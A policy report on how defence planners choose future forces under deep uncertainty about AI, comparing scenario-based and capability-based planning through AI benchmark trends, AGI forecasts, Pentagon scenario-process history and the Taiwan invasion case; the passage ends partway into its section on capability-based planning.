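# Scenario-Based and Capability-Based Defence Planning under Deep Uncertainty about AI

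## What defence planners decide and why AI makes it harder

Defence planning means deciding which forces a state should have in future. Defence ministries, the staffs of the armed services and the legislatures that approve the money decide on force structure (the number and kinds of units, platforms and people in a military), the equipment those units will carry, and the research that may produce later equipment. The US Department of Defense expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying its costliest weapons, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

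Defence planning differs from operational planning. An admiral who decides where to send eight submarines in a crisis is planning an operation with the forces already available. A ministry that decides whether the navy should own eight or twelve submarines in 2045 is doing defence planning, and the admiral of 2045 will have whatever that ministry ordered. Fitzsimmons (2018) makes the same distinction in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, where operational planning applies existing forces to today's threats and planning for future forces looks years or decades ahead. Fitzsimmons adds that the Pentagon runs the two processes so separately that current war plans and future scenarios end up competing for the same money.

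Predictions about war had a poor record long before AI. Fitzsimmons compares books by two well-known scholars of strategy, Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, and finds that both think people who predict the future of war usually get it wrong.

Planners have two main ways to decide which forces they need for an unknown future. In scenario-based planning, they describe one or more future conflicts, each with an enemy, a place and a warning time, and derive the forces needed to fight them. In capability-based planning (many US sources write "capabilities-based"), they start from the tasks a force must be able to perform across a wide range of challenges, then look for the mix of forces that performs those tasks acceptably within a budget.

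### Two meanings of "capability"

A military capability is a force's ability to carry out a task to a given standard under given conditions, such as finding a submarine in a particular stretch of ocean within a day in winter. AI researchers also use "capability" for what an AI system can do, such as label an image or solve a puzzle. This report calls that model capability. The two are easy to mix up, and an example of a submarine hunt, with invented numbers, shows how much damage confusing them can do.

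Suppose that sensors over a patrol area produce 10,000 recordings a day, one of which contains a submarine. A model flags the submarine 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the empty recordings. It would do well on a test, but at sea it would raise about 101 alarms a day, of which 100 would be false. If the force has only enough aircraft to check ten alarms a day, and cannot tell which are most likely to be real, it finds the submarine on about one day in ten. A planner who treated the model's 99% accuracy as a military capability might conclude that submarines can no longer hide, and stop buying them.

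Planners can just as easily underestimate the value of a small improvement in a test score. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the force gets about 11 alarms a day, checks ten, and finds the submarine on roughly nine days in ten. The test score has risen only from 99% to 99.9%, which hardly anyone would notice, but the military capability has risen ninefold. Doubling the number of aircraft without changing the model would have raised it only to about one day in five.

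Using the model for the task requires aircraft, crews, training and procedures. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) found that their interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. He compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

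### Risk and deep uncertainty

Much of the uncertainty planners face is risk, meaning that nobody knows the outcome but everyone agrees on the odds. If an interceptor hits its target 80% of the time in test firings, and one miss does not make another more likely, then two interceptors stop the target 96% of the time and three stop it 99.2% of the time. Planners can use these odds to work out how many interceptors to buy.

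Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. For example, planners face deep uncertainty about whether an adversary in 2045 will be able to track submarines with sensors that AI helped to invent. They have no test results, and experts disagree about whether AI will speed up the relevant physics research at all, so more data of the kind already available cannot settle the odds. Fitzsimmons quotes Paul Davis, a veteran defence analyst, who reported in 2016 that American defence secretaries and service chiefs knew they were planning under deep uncertainty and that analysis which suppressed it had served them badly.

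Forecasters assign probabilities to AI developments, but these change quickly and have little to do with military forces. That makes them difficult to use in defence planning, even if one could argue that assigning a probability turns any uncertainty into risk.

### What is known about AI's pace

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, stresses that players get no instructions or stated goal and have to work out the rules and what counts as winning from the game itself. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% at launch. Citing the Foundation's own analysis, the blogger ddxgz (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

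In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% only on the adapted setup.

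In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened in July when the company's researchers turned on these features for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

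The model was the same before and after, so an official who asked in July what GPT-5.6 Sol could do would have got answers that differed by a factor of three, depending on two settings. Pruet and colleagues similarly note that when a model reasons before it answers, a task that looks impossible at low effort may become possible with more computing. Planners need to know about capabilities in the 2030s and 2040s, but even the capabilities of current models are partly unknown.

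ARC Prize, which built the test, also misjudged how AI models would perform on it. Before the launch, it tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI models to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. Within six months GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

These scores are good evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but they do not measure military capability and are weak evidence of what any armed force could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize warns that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that a model that completes them has general human-level intelligence. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misinterprets what its user wanted. That would be a problem in a headquarters assistant, because orders in war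 are seldom complete.

### How far the forecasts disagree

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular AI panel, made up of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at prediction), about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' 50% date is 2047.

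Multiplying these through gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The remaining 40% covers the rest of the century and the possibility that it doesn't happen this century. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions do not combine into any one person's forecast. There are at least three reasons to be careful about using these odds for planning.

One is how quickly such forecasts become outdated. The same survey asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which maintains the measure, estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts had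 expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

Individual forecasters also change direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later over the course of 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but it is hard to decide the size of a navy using forecasts that move later one year and earlier the next.

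The forecast is also limited to office work. It doesn't cover sensors, missiles or a particular army's ability to absorb new software, so a planner who accepted every figure would still have to guess how model capability would translate into military capability.

Experts disagree even about how wide the disagreement over timing is. Pruet and colleagues write that much of the argument over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten. "Far more capable" is a looser standard than the panel's AGI, which explains some of the gap between these estimates and 2050, but probably not all of it.

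### Futures that cannot all be planned for

The OpenAI paper is useful here because it is about what defence leaders do not know. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, along with some experts on economics and science, and thank 18 of them by name, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Pruet and colleagues do not say how they chose the interviewees, what they asked or how many people held each view. All 18 work or worked at American institutions, and one is the chief economist of OpenAI, which sells the technology under discussion. The interviews are best read as testimony from well-placed people, not as evidence of what defence officials in general believe.

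Nobody the authors spoke to was confident they could predict the future of AI. Shanahan described decision-makers who hear in one place that AI will end the human race and in another that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

Two limiting cases describe how AI might improve as a country puts more resources into it. In one, AI improves gradually and behaves like other important technologies. A lagging country has little reason to attack the leader, because fighting would leave it worse off and it can live with being behind. In the other, AI improves abruptly and a small lead becomes a decisive advantage, which gives the lagging country a motive to strike before the gap opens. "Spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields such as cyber operations, falls between the two.

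Gradual and abrupt improvement in AI would call for different defence plans. Under gradual improvement, a submarine ordered now would probably keep most of its value for most of its life, and planners could adapt as they went. Under abrupt improvement, the warning time might be very short, and the most important targets might be data centres. Planners also do not know who the enemy would be. Pruet and colleagues reason that if crossing the important thresholds takes vastly more computing power than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will cross them. If it takes little, small groups might build destabilising weapons.

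AI matters most to deterrence if it speeds up science, but the authors describe disagreement about whether it will. Microsoft's chief executive aims to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI may slow science down by making flawed theories predict well enough that researchers keep them. The authors think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that few measurements exist.

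People also value the outcomes differently, so two officials could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to buy the software. Faster decisions in a crisis give one side an advantage, but the same paper lists them as a possible cause of escalation that neither side wants.

### Twelve years to field a weapon

Forces, by contrast, change slowly. GAO measures the time from a programme's start to its initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. For the largest US programmes, the expected time has risen to just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that have reached that point took 132 months on average, and 17 that have not are expected to take 149.

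Those figures probably understate the delays. The average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without officially moving the final date by much, and GAO expects more of those dates to slip. Some programmes never deliver at all. The Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling OCX, a new GPS satellite control system, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Pentagon has a faster route, intended to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies.

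AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% on the adapted setup in eight months, and a 12-year programme lasts eighteen times as long. A programme that starts in December 2026 and takes the expected 149 months will equip its first units in the spring of 2039, and the equipment will then serve for decades. The median expert gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Most programmes also fix their requirements years before they build anything, and GAO warns that they risk delivering systems that are already obsolete.

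Pruet and colleagues work through the case of the twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles and whose value depends on being hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, ten years would bring a century of advances, and by 2040 the science would have reached the point planners had expected in about 2130. That is fifty years of progress beyond what they had assumed for the end of the last boat's life, and it would come before that boat's first deployment. The factor of ten is hypothetical, and nobody has measured an acceleration of that size, but GAO reports that the first boat is already at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

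## Planning from scenarios

Planners who write a scenario choose an enemy, a place and a warning time, and usually a year and the forces on each side. Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a U.S. Army War College monograph, traces the American practice to the early twentieth century, when officers drew up "color plans" for wars with Japan (Orange), Germany (Black) and the United Kingdom (Red).

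### Four uses of a scenario

A point scenario is a single conflict with fixed assumptions about the enemy, the warning time, the place and the forces. Fixing these assumptions lets analysts calculate what a force needs, but the answer holds only for that conflict.

Planners who use a bounding threat pick an enemy so demanding that they assume a force able to beat it can also cope with lesser ones. They then need only one scenario, but the whole plan depends on that assumption being right.

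Planners who doubt that assumption write a set of scenarios, which may describe several wars or several versions of one war with different allies, warning times or enemy weapons. The scenario space is the whole range of circumstances they could describe by varying the assumptions. Planners can't write out all of it, so they have to choose which versions to study.

Scenarios can also be used to explore alternative futures without sizing a force. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, used them in the early Cold War to think about nuclear war. Peter Schwartz later developed them for multinational companies as a way to organise people's beliefs about the different futures in which their decisions might have to work. More recently, *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023) describes four hypothetical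 wars between great powers and examines how the strategic environment would change after each.

### From a scenario to a list of forces

Planners use several steps to work out what force a scenario requires, and an example with invented numbers shows what each step adds. Suppose a country wants to be able to stop an invasion of an allied island in 2035.

The threat is a fleet of 120 transport ships, and analysts judge the landing will fail if the defenders sink 80. Intelligence services will detect the preparations ten days before the fleet sails, and the crossing takes two days. The defenders' bombers need five days to reach bases within range, so they will arrive in time. Under the concept of operations, the plan for how the force would fight, the bombers fire anti-ship missiles at the fleet while it crosses.

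Planners can then calculate the force list. If each missile has a one-in-four chance of sinking a transport, sinking 80 ships takes 320 missiles on average. A bomber carries 16 missiles, so the defenders need 20 flights, or ten a day. If each working bomber flies once a day and a third of the bombers are under repair at any time, the country needs 15 bombers.

Those numbers are averages, and a force that matches them would succeed only about half the time. Analysts therefore simulate the battle many times, with chance outcomes varying between runs. If each missile hits or misses independently of the others, the defenders need about 375 missiles to sink 80 ships in 95% of the runs, which takes 18 bombers. If the country owns 12 bombers and 200 missiles, the planners ask for the missing six bombers and 175 missiles.

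Now suppose that AI helps the enemy's ships recognise incoming missiles, and each missile's chance of success falls to one in eight. The defenders would then need about 760 missiles and 36 bombers. If instead the missiles work as expected but the warning is three days rather than ten, the bombers would arrive as the fleet lands, and buying more of them would not help. The country would have to base some of them closer to the island or use something else.

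The gap can be six bombers, 24 bombers or a problem that no number of bombers will solve, depending on two lines in the scenario. Calculating the gap is easier than choosing the right scenario, and a planner with a good simulation can calculate it very precisely for the wrong scenario.

### One enemy, then two

One threat bounds another only if it requires at least as much of every item on the force list. A war that needs more tanks but fewer cargo aircraft than another does not bound it, no matter how severe it is.

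In the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies came reasonably close to meeting that condition for the United States. They had more tanks, aircraft, submarines and nuclear weapons than any other enemy. They also remained the main enemy for decades, so planners could study them in detail, and a weapon that took ten years to build would still face the opponent it was meant for. Fitzsimmons writes that Cold War scenarios often, though not always, concentrated on Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces. Lee (2025), in *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario*, credits planning from scenarios with helping to produce AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine for fighting in Europe, and with guiding the American victory over Iraq in 1991. But an army that was ready for the Soviets was not automatically ready for Vietnam, where the war was smaller than the one planners feared in Europe but demanded different skills.

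A simple strategy also helped defence secretaries refuse requests. Fitzsimmons cites the political scientist Arnold Kanter, who compared the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations. Eisenhower relied mainly on nuclear weapons, so a service that wanted more conventional forces had to challenge the whole strategy. Kennedy wanted options against a wide range of Soviet challenges, so every service could argue that its favourite programme added an option, and his officials had to rebut those claims one at a time. Planning for more possibilities can make it harder to refuse requests, a drawback that critics of single scenarios tend to leave out.

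The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the bounding threat. The Bottom-Up Review of 1993, the Pentagon's first full attempt under President Clinton to size the force for the new era, called for a force that could fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the illustrative enemies. This two-war construct had a sensible purpose, since a country that can fight only one war invites a second enemy to attack while it is busy.

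But the two wars were rather alike. In both, a regional army crosses a border and American forces rush to help an ally. Planning for the second war called for a larger force but added little variety, and meanwhile American forces in the 1990s were going to Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. According to Fitzsimmons, the officials who redesigned the process in 2002 thought the Pentagon relied too heavily on this pair of wars and did not account for uncertainty, either in the kinds of war it considered or in the assumptions within each war.

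The construct may have mattered less than either side of that argument supposed. Cohen (2018), in *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, looked at a dozen major American reviews over 25 years and found that budget cuts drove short-term decisions more than events abroad did. He thinks this may not be so bad, because a government that is poor at predicting threats has reason to change its forces slowly. His reasoning is weaker if AI makes threats change quickly.

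### Support for Strategic Analysis

The Pentagon's joint scenario process, which began in 2002, is the best documented attempt to plan from scenarios on a large scale. Officials interviewed for GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) said it grew out of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's frustration with the services' separate analyses. In the 1990s each service had its own scenarios, threat estimates and models, and its analysis tended to favour the forces it already preferred. If the Navy asked for ships and the Air Force for fighters, the secretary had no common basis for choosing, and meetings stalled over whose assumptions were right.

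The Pentagon called the new process the Analytic Agenda and renamed it Support for Strategic Analysis in 2010. It was supposed to give all the services the same scenarios and data, cover a wider range of wars than those against Iraq and North Korea, and get senior leaders to choose the assumptions themselves.

Three offices divided the work. The policy office wrote a short scenario with the threat, the objectives and the main assumptions. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, wrote the concept of operations and listed the main forces, such as ships and fighter squadrons. The cost-assessment office, now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, turned this into a detailed list of units and a data set for simulating the whole campaign. The services then based their own analyses on these.

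Davis's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016), a study that Congress requested, explains that the policy office's scenarios included many difficulties and uncertainties. Once the scenarios passed to the next office, however, the concept of operations followed only one narrow path through them. The detailed version was meant to be a starting point for variations, but each variation needed a new concept and new data, so analysts seldom tried any.

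The Pentagon created its scenario process to get away from point scenarios, but the process was producing more of them, at great expense. Officials told GAO that building and approving one detailed version for one threat took between one and two years. A scenario with six uncertain assumptions, each of which can take three values, has 729 versions, so a single team finishing one a year would need 729 years. In 2005 the policy office stopped listing alternative values for the assumptions, partly because analysts were not using them. Some participants thought this abandoned the purpose of the exercise.

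### Six recurring dilemmas

Fitzsimmons describes six dilemmas that recurred throughout the history of the process. None is a strict contradiction, and the Pentagon might have satisfied both sides of each with enough money and central control, but in practice different offices wanted different things.

1. How likely does a war have to be before it deserves a plan? Nobody can check the answer, so staffs argued about everything from whether the United States would really send troops to a given continent to how much aircraft parking an ally would offer at a commercial airport.
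2. Should analysts study a few wars in depth or many in outline? Uncertainty calls for many, but combat is complicated and the habits of the staffs pulled them towards a few.
3. Should the process follow a long, orderly timetable or respond to what leaders want to know now? Every new idea from a secretary disrupted the work on the data.
4. Should scenarios come from open collaboration or from people trying out new ideas? Collaboration gave them credibility in budget fights, but participants usually paid for it with compromises. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, each got some of it.
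5. Should the force come from the war plans that commanders have today or from wars that might happen later, given that the two compete for the same money?
6. Who decides how the imaginary war is fought, civilian officials or military officers? In the first years the policy office wrote concepts of operations into its scenarios, which caused constant friction until the Joint Staff took over more of that work.

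The conflict between collaboration and new ideas matters most for AI. Fitzsimmons gives the example of drone swarms, which might be the best way to attack a particular target. Existing doctrine did not cover them, so the scenario's drafters would have to choose another method. This can become circular, because a new weapon needs a doctrine before it can enter the scenario, and a place in the scenario before anyone will buy enough of it to develop a doctrine.

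The slow timetable is also a problem. A detailed version begun in March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, would win approval in March 2027 at the earliest, and by then any estimate of the enemy's AI in it would be a year old.

### The process meets a real decision

By some accounts the process was most influential in 2009 and 2010. It had by then produced dozens of scenarios and combined them into three alternative futures, each with several wars and smaller operations spread over a ten-year timeline. These futures formed the basis of the force-sizing rules in the 2010 defence review.

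In 2011 Christine Fox, the director of the cost-assessment office, pulled most of her staff's effort out of it. The office stopped making the detailed versions and disbanded its campaign-simulation team. GAO says the detailed versions ended in 2012, but the accounts otherwise agree. Fox wanted the staff for other work, and she and others thought the simulations needed so many inputs that even the modellers could not fully understand the results. Many officials also believed the services were using the analysis to justify programmes they had already decided on.

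Davis reports that the services all formally objected to the decision because they used the detailed versions for their own studies. Some senior officials thought the process had been a valuable source of expertise behind the scenes and that the services would be less willing to work together without it. Davis agreed with much of what each side said, concluding that the criticisms of the process were sound but that the Pentagon had lost something it needed to rebuild in a different form.

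The same year, the Pentagon faced the kind of decision its scenarios had been built for. In April 2011 President Obama told it to find another $400 billion of savings over ten years, and in August the Budget Control Act required slightly more. Leaders had to decide which missions they could afford and which forces those missions needed. Fitzsimmons describes what happened next.

The Joint Staff and the cost-assessment office had both helped to build the official scenarios, but each ran a competing analysis based on current war plans and data on current operations instead. Editors removed every reference to the scenario process from the final draft of the planning guidance issued by Leon Panetta, the new defence secretary. A second working group began that autumn, and the policy office pressed for more use of the scenarios, with little success. Many participants, especially field commanders,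 doubted the scenarios, and some leaders wanted to add imaginary wars of their own. The review ended with a tabletop wargame, for which the staff put together scenarios from several sources. Fitzsimmons concludes that the process had "not much" influence on the resulting strategy, which the Pentagon published in 2012.

The process did not recover. The Joint Staff withdrew in 2015 and disbanded its scenario team in 2017, and one official told Fitzsimmons that the process had "completely unraveled".

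### What an insider can and cannot show

Fitzsimmons worked in this system as a staff member and a consultant, and he advised the policy office that wrote the scenarios. He also interviewed more than a dozen unnamed current and former officials. His account is good evidence of how the offices behaved and what people in them thought of the scenarios. It is weaker evidence of why the secretaries made their choices. He points out, for instance, that three recent secretaries never mention the process in their memoirs, but few people would mention an analytic procedure in a memoir even if they had relied on it.

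The history also cannot show that scenarios produce bad forces. Leaders mostly ignored the scenarios when they made the big decisions, so nobody learned what a force built from them would look like or how it would perform in a war. Fitzsimmons thinks the process worked better for choosing the details of individual weapons, where analysts want depth and will accept fixed assumptions. Leaders deciding the overall shape of the force need many possibilities and little detail. He would have the Joint Staff write detailed scenarios for weapons programmes, starting partly from current war plans, while the policy office made up rough scenarios for strategy as it needed them, without formal approval. Analysts could then explore a scenario with a drone swarm without first getting every service to agree to it.

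Scenarios may not be the main problem. Fitzsimmons cites two studies of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who introduced formal budget analysis in the 1960s. Both found that he won about as many disputes with the armed services as secretaries who did not use it. If formal analysis of any kind has little influence on large decisions, replacing scenarios with another method might not help much.

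### What GAO found and what came next

GAO examined the process independently between 2017 and 2019, using documents and interviews with the offices involved, and reached similar conclusions. By September 2018 the library contained no detailed scenarios for any threat. The Joint Staff had withdrawn all its concepts of operations that March because they were out of date or did not fit the new defence strategy. Officials said the old concepts assumed that the United States would win by overwhelming force, which was unrealistic against an advanced enemy.

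GAO also found that the services had little interest in questioning their own plans. Officials said that the services were reluctant to do or share unconventional studies because they feared losing forces. They also said that the services had used their part in drafting the scenarios to get their favourite units included. All four services tended to assume that their units would be ready when a war came, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. No office was responsible for comparing options such as more ships and more fighters.

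One exception shows what the process could have done. Before its 2019 budget request, the Air Force tested how buying F-35 fighters at different rates would change risk. It found that it could lower the risk by holding the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions. This is the same kind of trade as that between bombers and missiles in the invented invasion, and nobody could have found it by calculating a single force list.

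The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but said that the process had been poorly implemented and was not fundamentally unsound. It added that the services routinely tested their assumptions for internal use. The claim about implementation is hard to refute, since a better-run process might have worked. But the Pentagon had tried to repair the process several times, including in 2005, 2006, 2014 and 2016, and after that many attempts it is hard to keep blaming management. A congressional staffer quoted in Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* said that the strategy had called for urgent change at significant scale but the result was "slow change at small scale".

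In April 2021 the deputy defence secretary created an Analysis Working Group, which can give an independent view of any analysis behind a decision that goes to the secretary or deputy secretary. A February 2022 memorandum requires every study of a joint campaign to include at least one case built on a common starting point, and the department expects other cases that depart from it. Studies must offer leaders several options and spell out the main assumptions. Analysts must also test what happens if a new technology performs better or worse than expected.

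That last rule applies directly to AI. In the invented example, it would make analysts show leaders the answer for a missile that hits one time in eight as well as one time in four. GAO has marked all three of its recommendations as implemented, mainly because of these memoranda, and the Pentagon has also updated its most important scenarios. However, the memoranda do not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date, and GAO's record includes no example of a force that grew or shrank because of the new rules. On the public evidence, a committee and a set of standards for studies that other offices carry out have replaced Support for Strategic Analysis as of 2026.

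### Why planners keep using them

The services continued to plan from scenarios despite these problems. In 2018, when two of the three offices in charge had left, all four services told GAO that they still needed the products and were using them. Some had been updating the old concepts of operations on their own, so their results were no longer comparable.

A scenario also makes planners consider specifics. The five days that the bombers need to reach their bases become a problem only when the scenario gives three days' warning. A general requirement for "long-range strike" would not have revealed this problem. Leaders can also follow a story about a war much more easily than a table of requirements. Even the 2011 review, whose analysts worked mostly from current war plans, ended with the Pentagon's leaders talking through a few scenarios.

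People also get attached to a scenario's particulars. The policy staff repeatedly said that their scenarios were only starting points, while the services fought over each assumption as though it would be permanent. Fitzsimmons thinks the services had a point, because so much effort went into the scenarios that little was left for analysis, and the starting points often became the conclusions.

### The Taiwan invasion as a test case

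American defence planning now centres on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to the editor's note to Greitens's *Planning for Protracted Conflict With China* (2025), defending the island against invasion has been at the top of US defence planning goals under both Biden and Trump. Lee, who directs RAND's programme on acquisition and technology policy, describes the standard scenario as a short, decisive war in which China launches a large amphibious assault and American forces respond quickly and stop it.

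Its supporters use it as a bounding threat, arguing that if the United States can win there, it is probably ready for anything less demanding. Lee thinks this is sensible up to a point, and wants the Pentagon to buy as many ready-to-deploy weapons designed for this war as it can. But she sees several dangers in letting one scenario dominate. Planners can become fixed on assumptions that suit a particular service or leave out the hardest problems, such as supplying forces while the enemy attacks the supply lines. A scenario also tends to present war as a series of predictable phases. And China can concentrate on the same war, because it doesn't have to worry about what else the Americans might be preparing.

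The Taiwan scenario is also likely to become less realistic as planners look further ahead. Lee worries that buying for a war in the near future will squeeze out slower and riskier projects that could matter more later, such as stealthy submarines and, perhaps, fully autonomous robotic systems. She does not estimate how much money the scenario has diverted from such projects.

Planners can check whether the invasion really bounds other wars with China by describing those wars. RAND researchers, including Lee, did this in *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025), which uses nine scenarios to explore whether competition between the United States and China could lead to wars longer than those in the usual planning scenarios. The nine are set in places ranging from the Indian Ocean to the space between the Earth and the Moon. In a Taipei Times column (2025), Liao Ming-hui, a researcher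 at a Taiwanese economic institute, describes the two that directly involve Taiwan.

One scenario begins with the familiar invasion. The United States intervenes, both sides suffer catastrophic losses and neither can win. Each then strikes a few targets on the other's territory to show resolve, and the war turns into a long exchange of non-nuclear missile strikes on civilian infrastructure and cultural monuments. In the other scenario, China blockades the island without ever landing. The United States responds with an airlift bigger than the one that supplied Berlin in 1948, while it and its allies cut off oil shipments entering the South China Sea. Both sides settle into a low-intensity war of attrition.

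The force from the invented example, with 18 bombers and 375 missiles to sink a fleet in two days, would be little use in the blockade, which would require cargo aircraft, fuel and spare parts for months. It would not be enough for the long missile war either, because it would run out of missiles on the second day. The invasion may well be the worst of these wars, but it does not require more of everything, so a force that can win it is not necessarily ready for the others. Greitens (2025) makes a related point in the *Washington Quarterly*, cataloguing the ways a long war with China could begin and asking how each would shape the war that follows.

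RAND's nine scenarios show that long wars are plausible but not that they are likely, so a planner with a limited budget could accept all nine and still spend most of the money on stopping an invasion. Lee does not object to that. She says policymakers need not meet all the other demands immediately and completely, as long as they know about them and keep correcting for the distortion. The disagreement is over how much to spend preparing for the other wars, and describing more of them will not settle it.

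AI makes the length of the war in a scenario especially hard to set. Liao writes that technologies such as AI, uncrewed aircraft and cyberwarfare would make wars longer and harder to predict. In the abrupt case that Pruet and colleagues describe, a small lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage, which suggests that a war could end very quickly. A planner who writes "thirty days" into a point scenario is assuming an answer to this disputed question, perhaps without noticing.

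Lee proposes using other methods alongside the Taiwan scenario. She takes the idea from *The Art of Strategy and Force Planning* (Bartlett, Holman and Somes, 1995), which catalogued the ways of planning a force and, on her account, argued for combining several of them. Her list includes red teams, which play the enemy and look for weaknesses, and historical study. Systems thinking traces how one event sets off others, such as a Chinese strike on American ports that slows every later deployment. Net assessment compares the strengths of two rivals over many years, and Lee credits it with underpinning stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. She admits that many of these methods may still use scenarios and that the services would try to bend them too. Her list also includes capability-based planning, which does not require planners to name an enemy first.

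## Planning from capabilities

The RAND analyst Paul Davis defined capabilities-based planning in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) as planning "under uncertainty" for capabilities that will suit a wide range of present-day challenges, within an economic framework that forces planners to choose. In *A Guide to Capability-Based Planning (CBP)* (2019), a handbook for foreign defence ministries, Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues call this the most widely cited definition.

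Davis opens with uncertainty because planners had been treating it as an annoyance. If a war might come with an hour's warning or a week's, analysts have to work out what happens in both cases before anyone decides what to buy.

A force that faces a wide range of challenges needs a general ability to cope, including with problems nobody has described yet. The 18 bombers and 375 missiles in the invented island defence solve one well-defined problem. A capability-based planner would also ask how well the same spending would work in a blockade, with less warning or against better enemy defences.

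Planners have a limited budget, so they can't respond to uncertainty by buying some of everything. Davis rejects the old argument over whether strategy or the budget comes first. In his approach, planners estimate how well the force could deal with each concern, and at what risk. Leaders then decide how much is enough and set a budget, and planners fit the programme to it.

Davis did not claim to have invented the method. One of his examples is a 1979 Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf, of which he was the lead author. The United States had almost no forces there and would have needed months to send more than a token number. The study led the Pentagon to develop ships loaded in advance with equipment for three Marine brigades, and planners measured progress by how many forces could reach the Gulf by a given day. They stressed from the start that the brigades could fight anywhere, and American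 forces used the results in the Gulf War of 1991. The example is less clear-cut than Davis suggests, because the study illustrated its case with an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, which is what led to that war, so supporters of scenario-based planning could also cite it.

### The 2001 defence review

The method became official American policy in the Quadrennial Defense Review of 30 September 2001, a review of strategy and forces that Congress then required every four years. Michael Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, reprinted the key passage in a 2015 USNI News article. According to the review, the United States could not know who would threaten it decades later, but it could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. Planners would therefore focus more on "how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary was or where the war took place.

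The passage differs somewhat from Davis's definition. It starts with the enemy's capabilities, moves on to those American forces will need, and leaves out the budget. A reader could easily conclude that the Pentagon meant to list enemy weapons and buy something to beat each one. Davis wrote a few months later that he intended to be consistent with the review, but he described a much more demanding approach.

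### From wars to missions

Davis's planners begin by listing scenarios by name only. His own list has 15, including a North Korean invasion of the South, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, and American attacks on drug lords in Latin America. The list is meant to broaden people's imaginations. It can't be used for calculations because it doesn't specify warning times, allies or forces.

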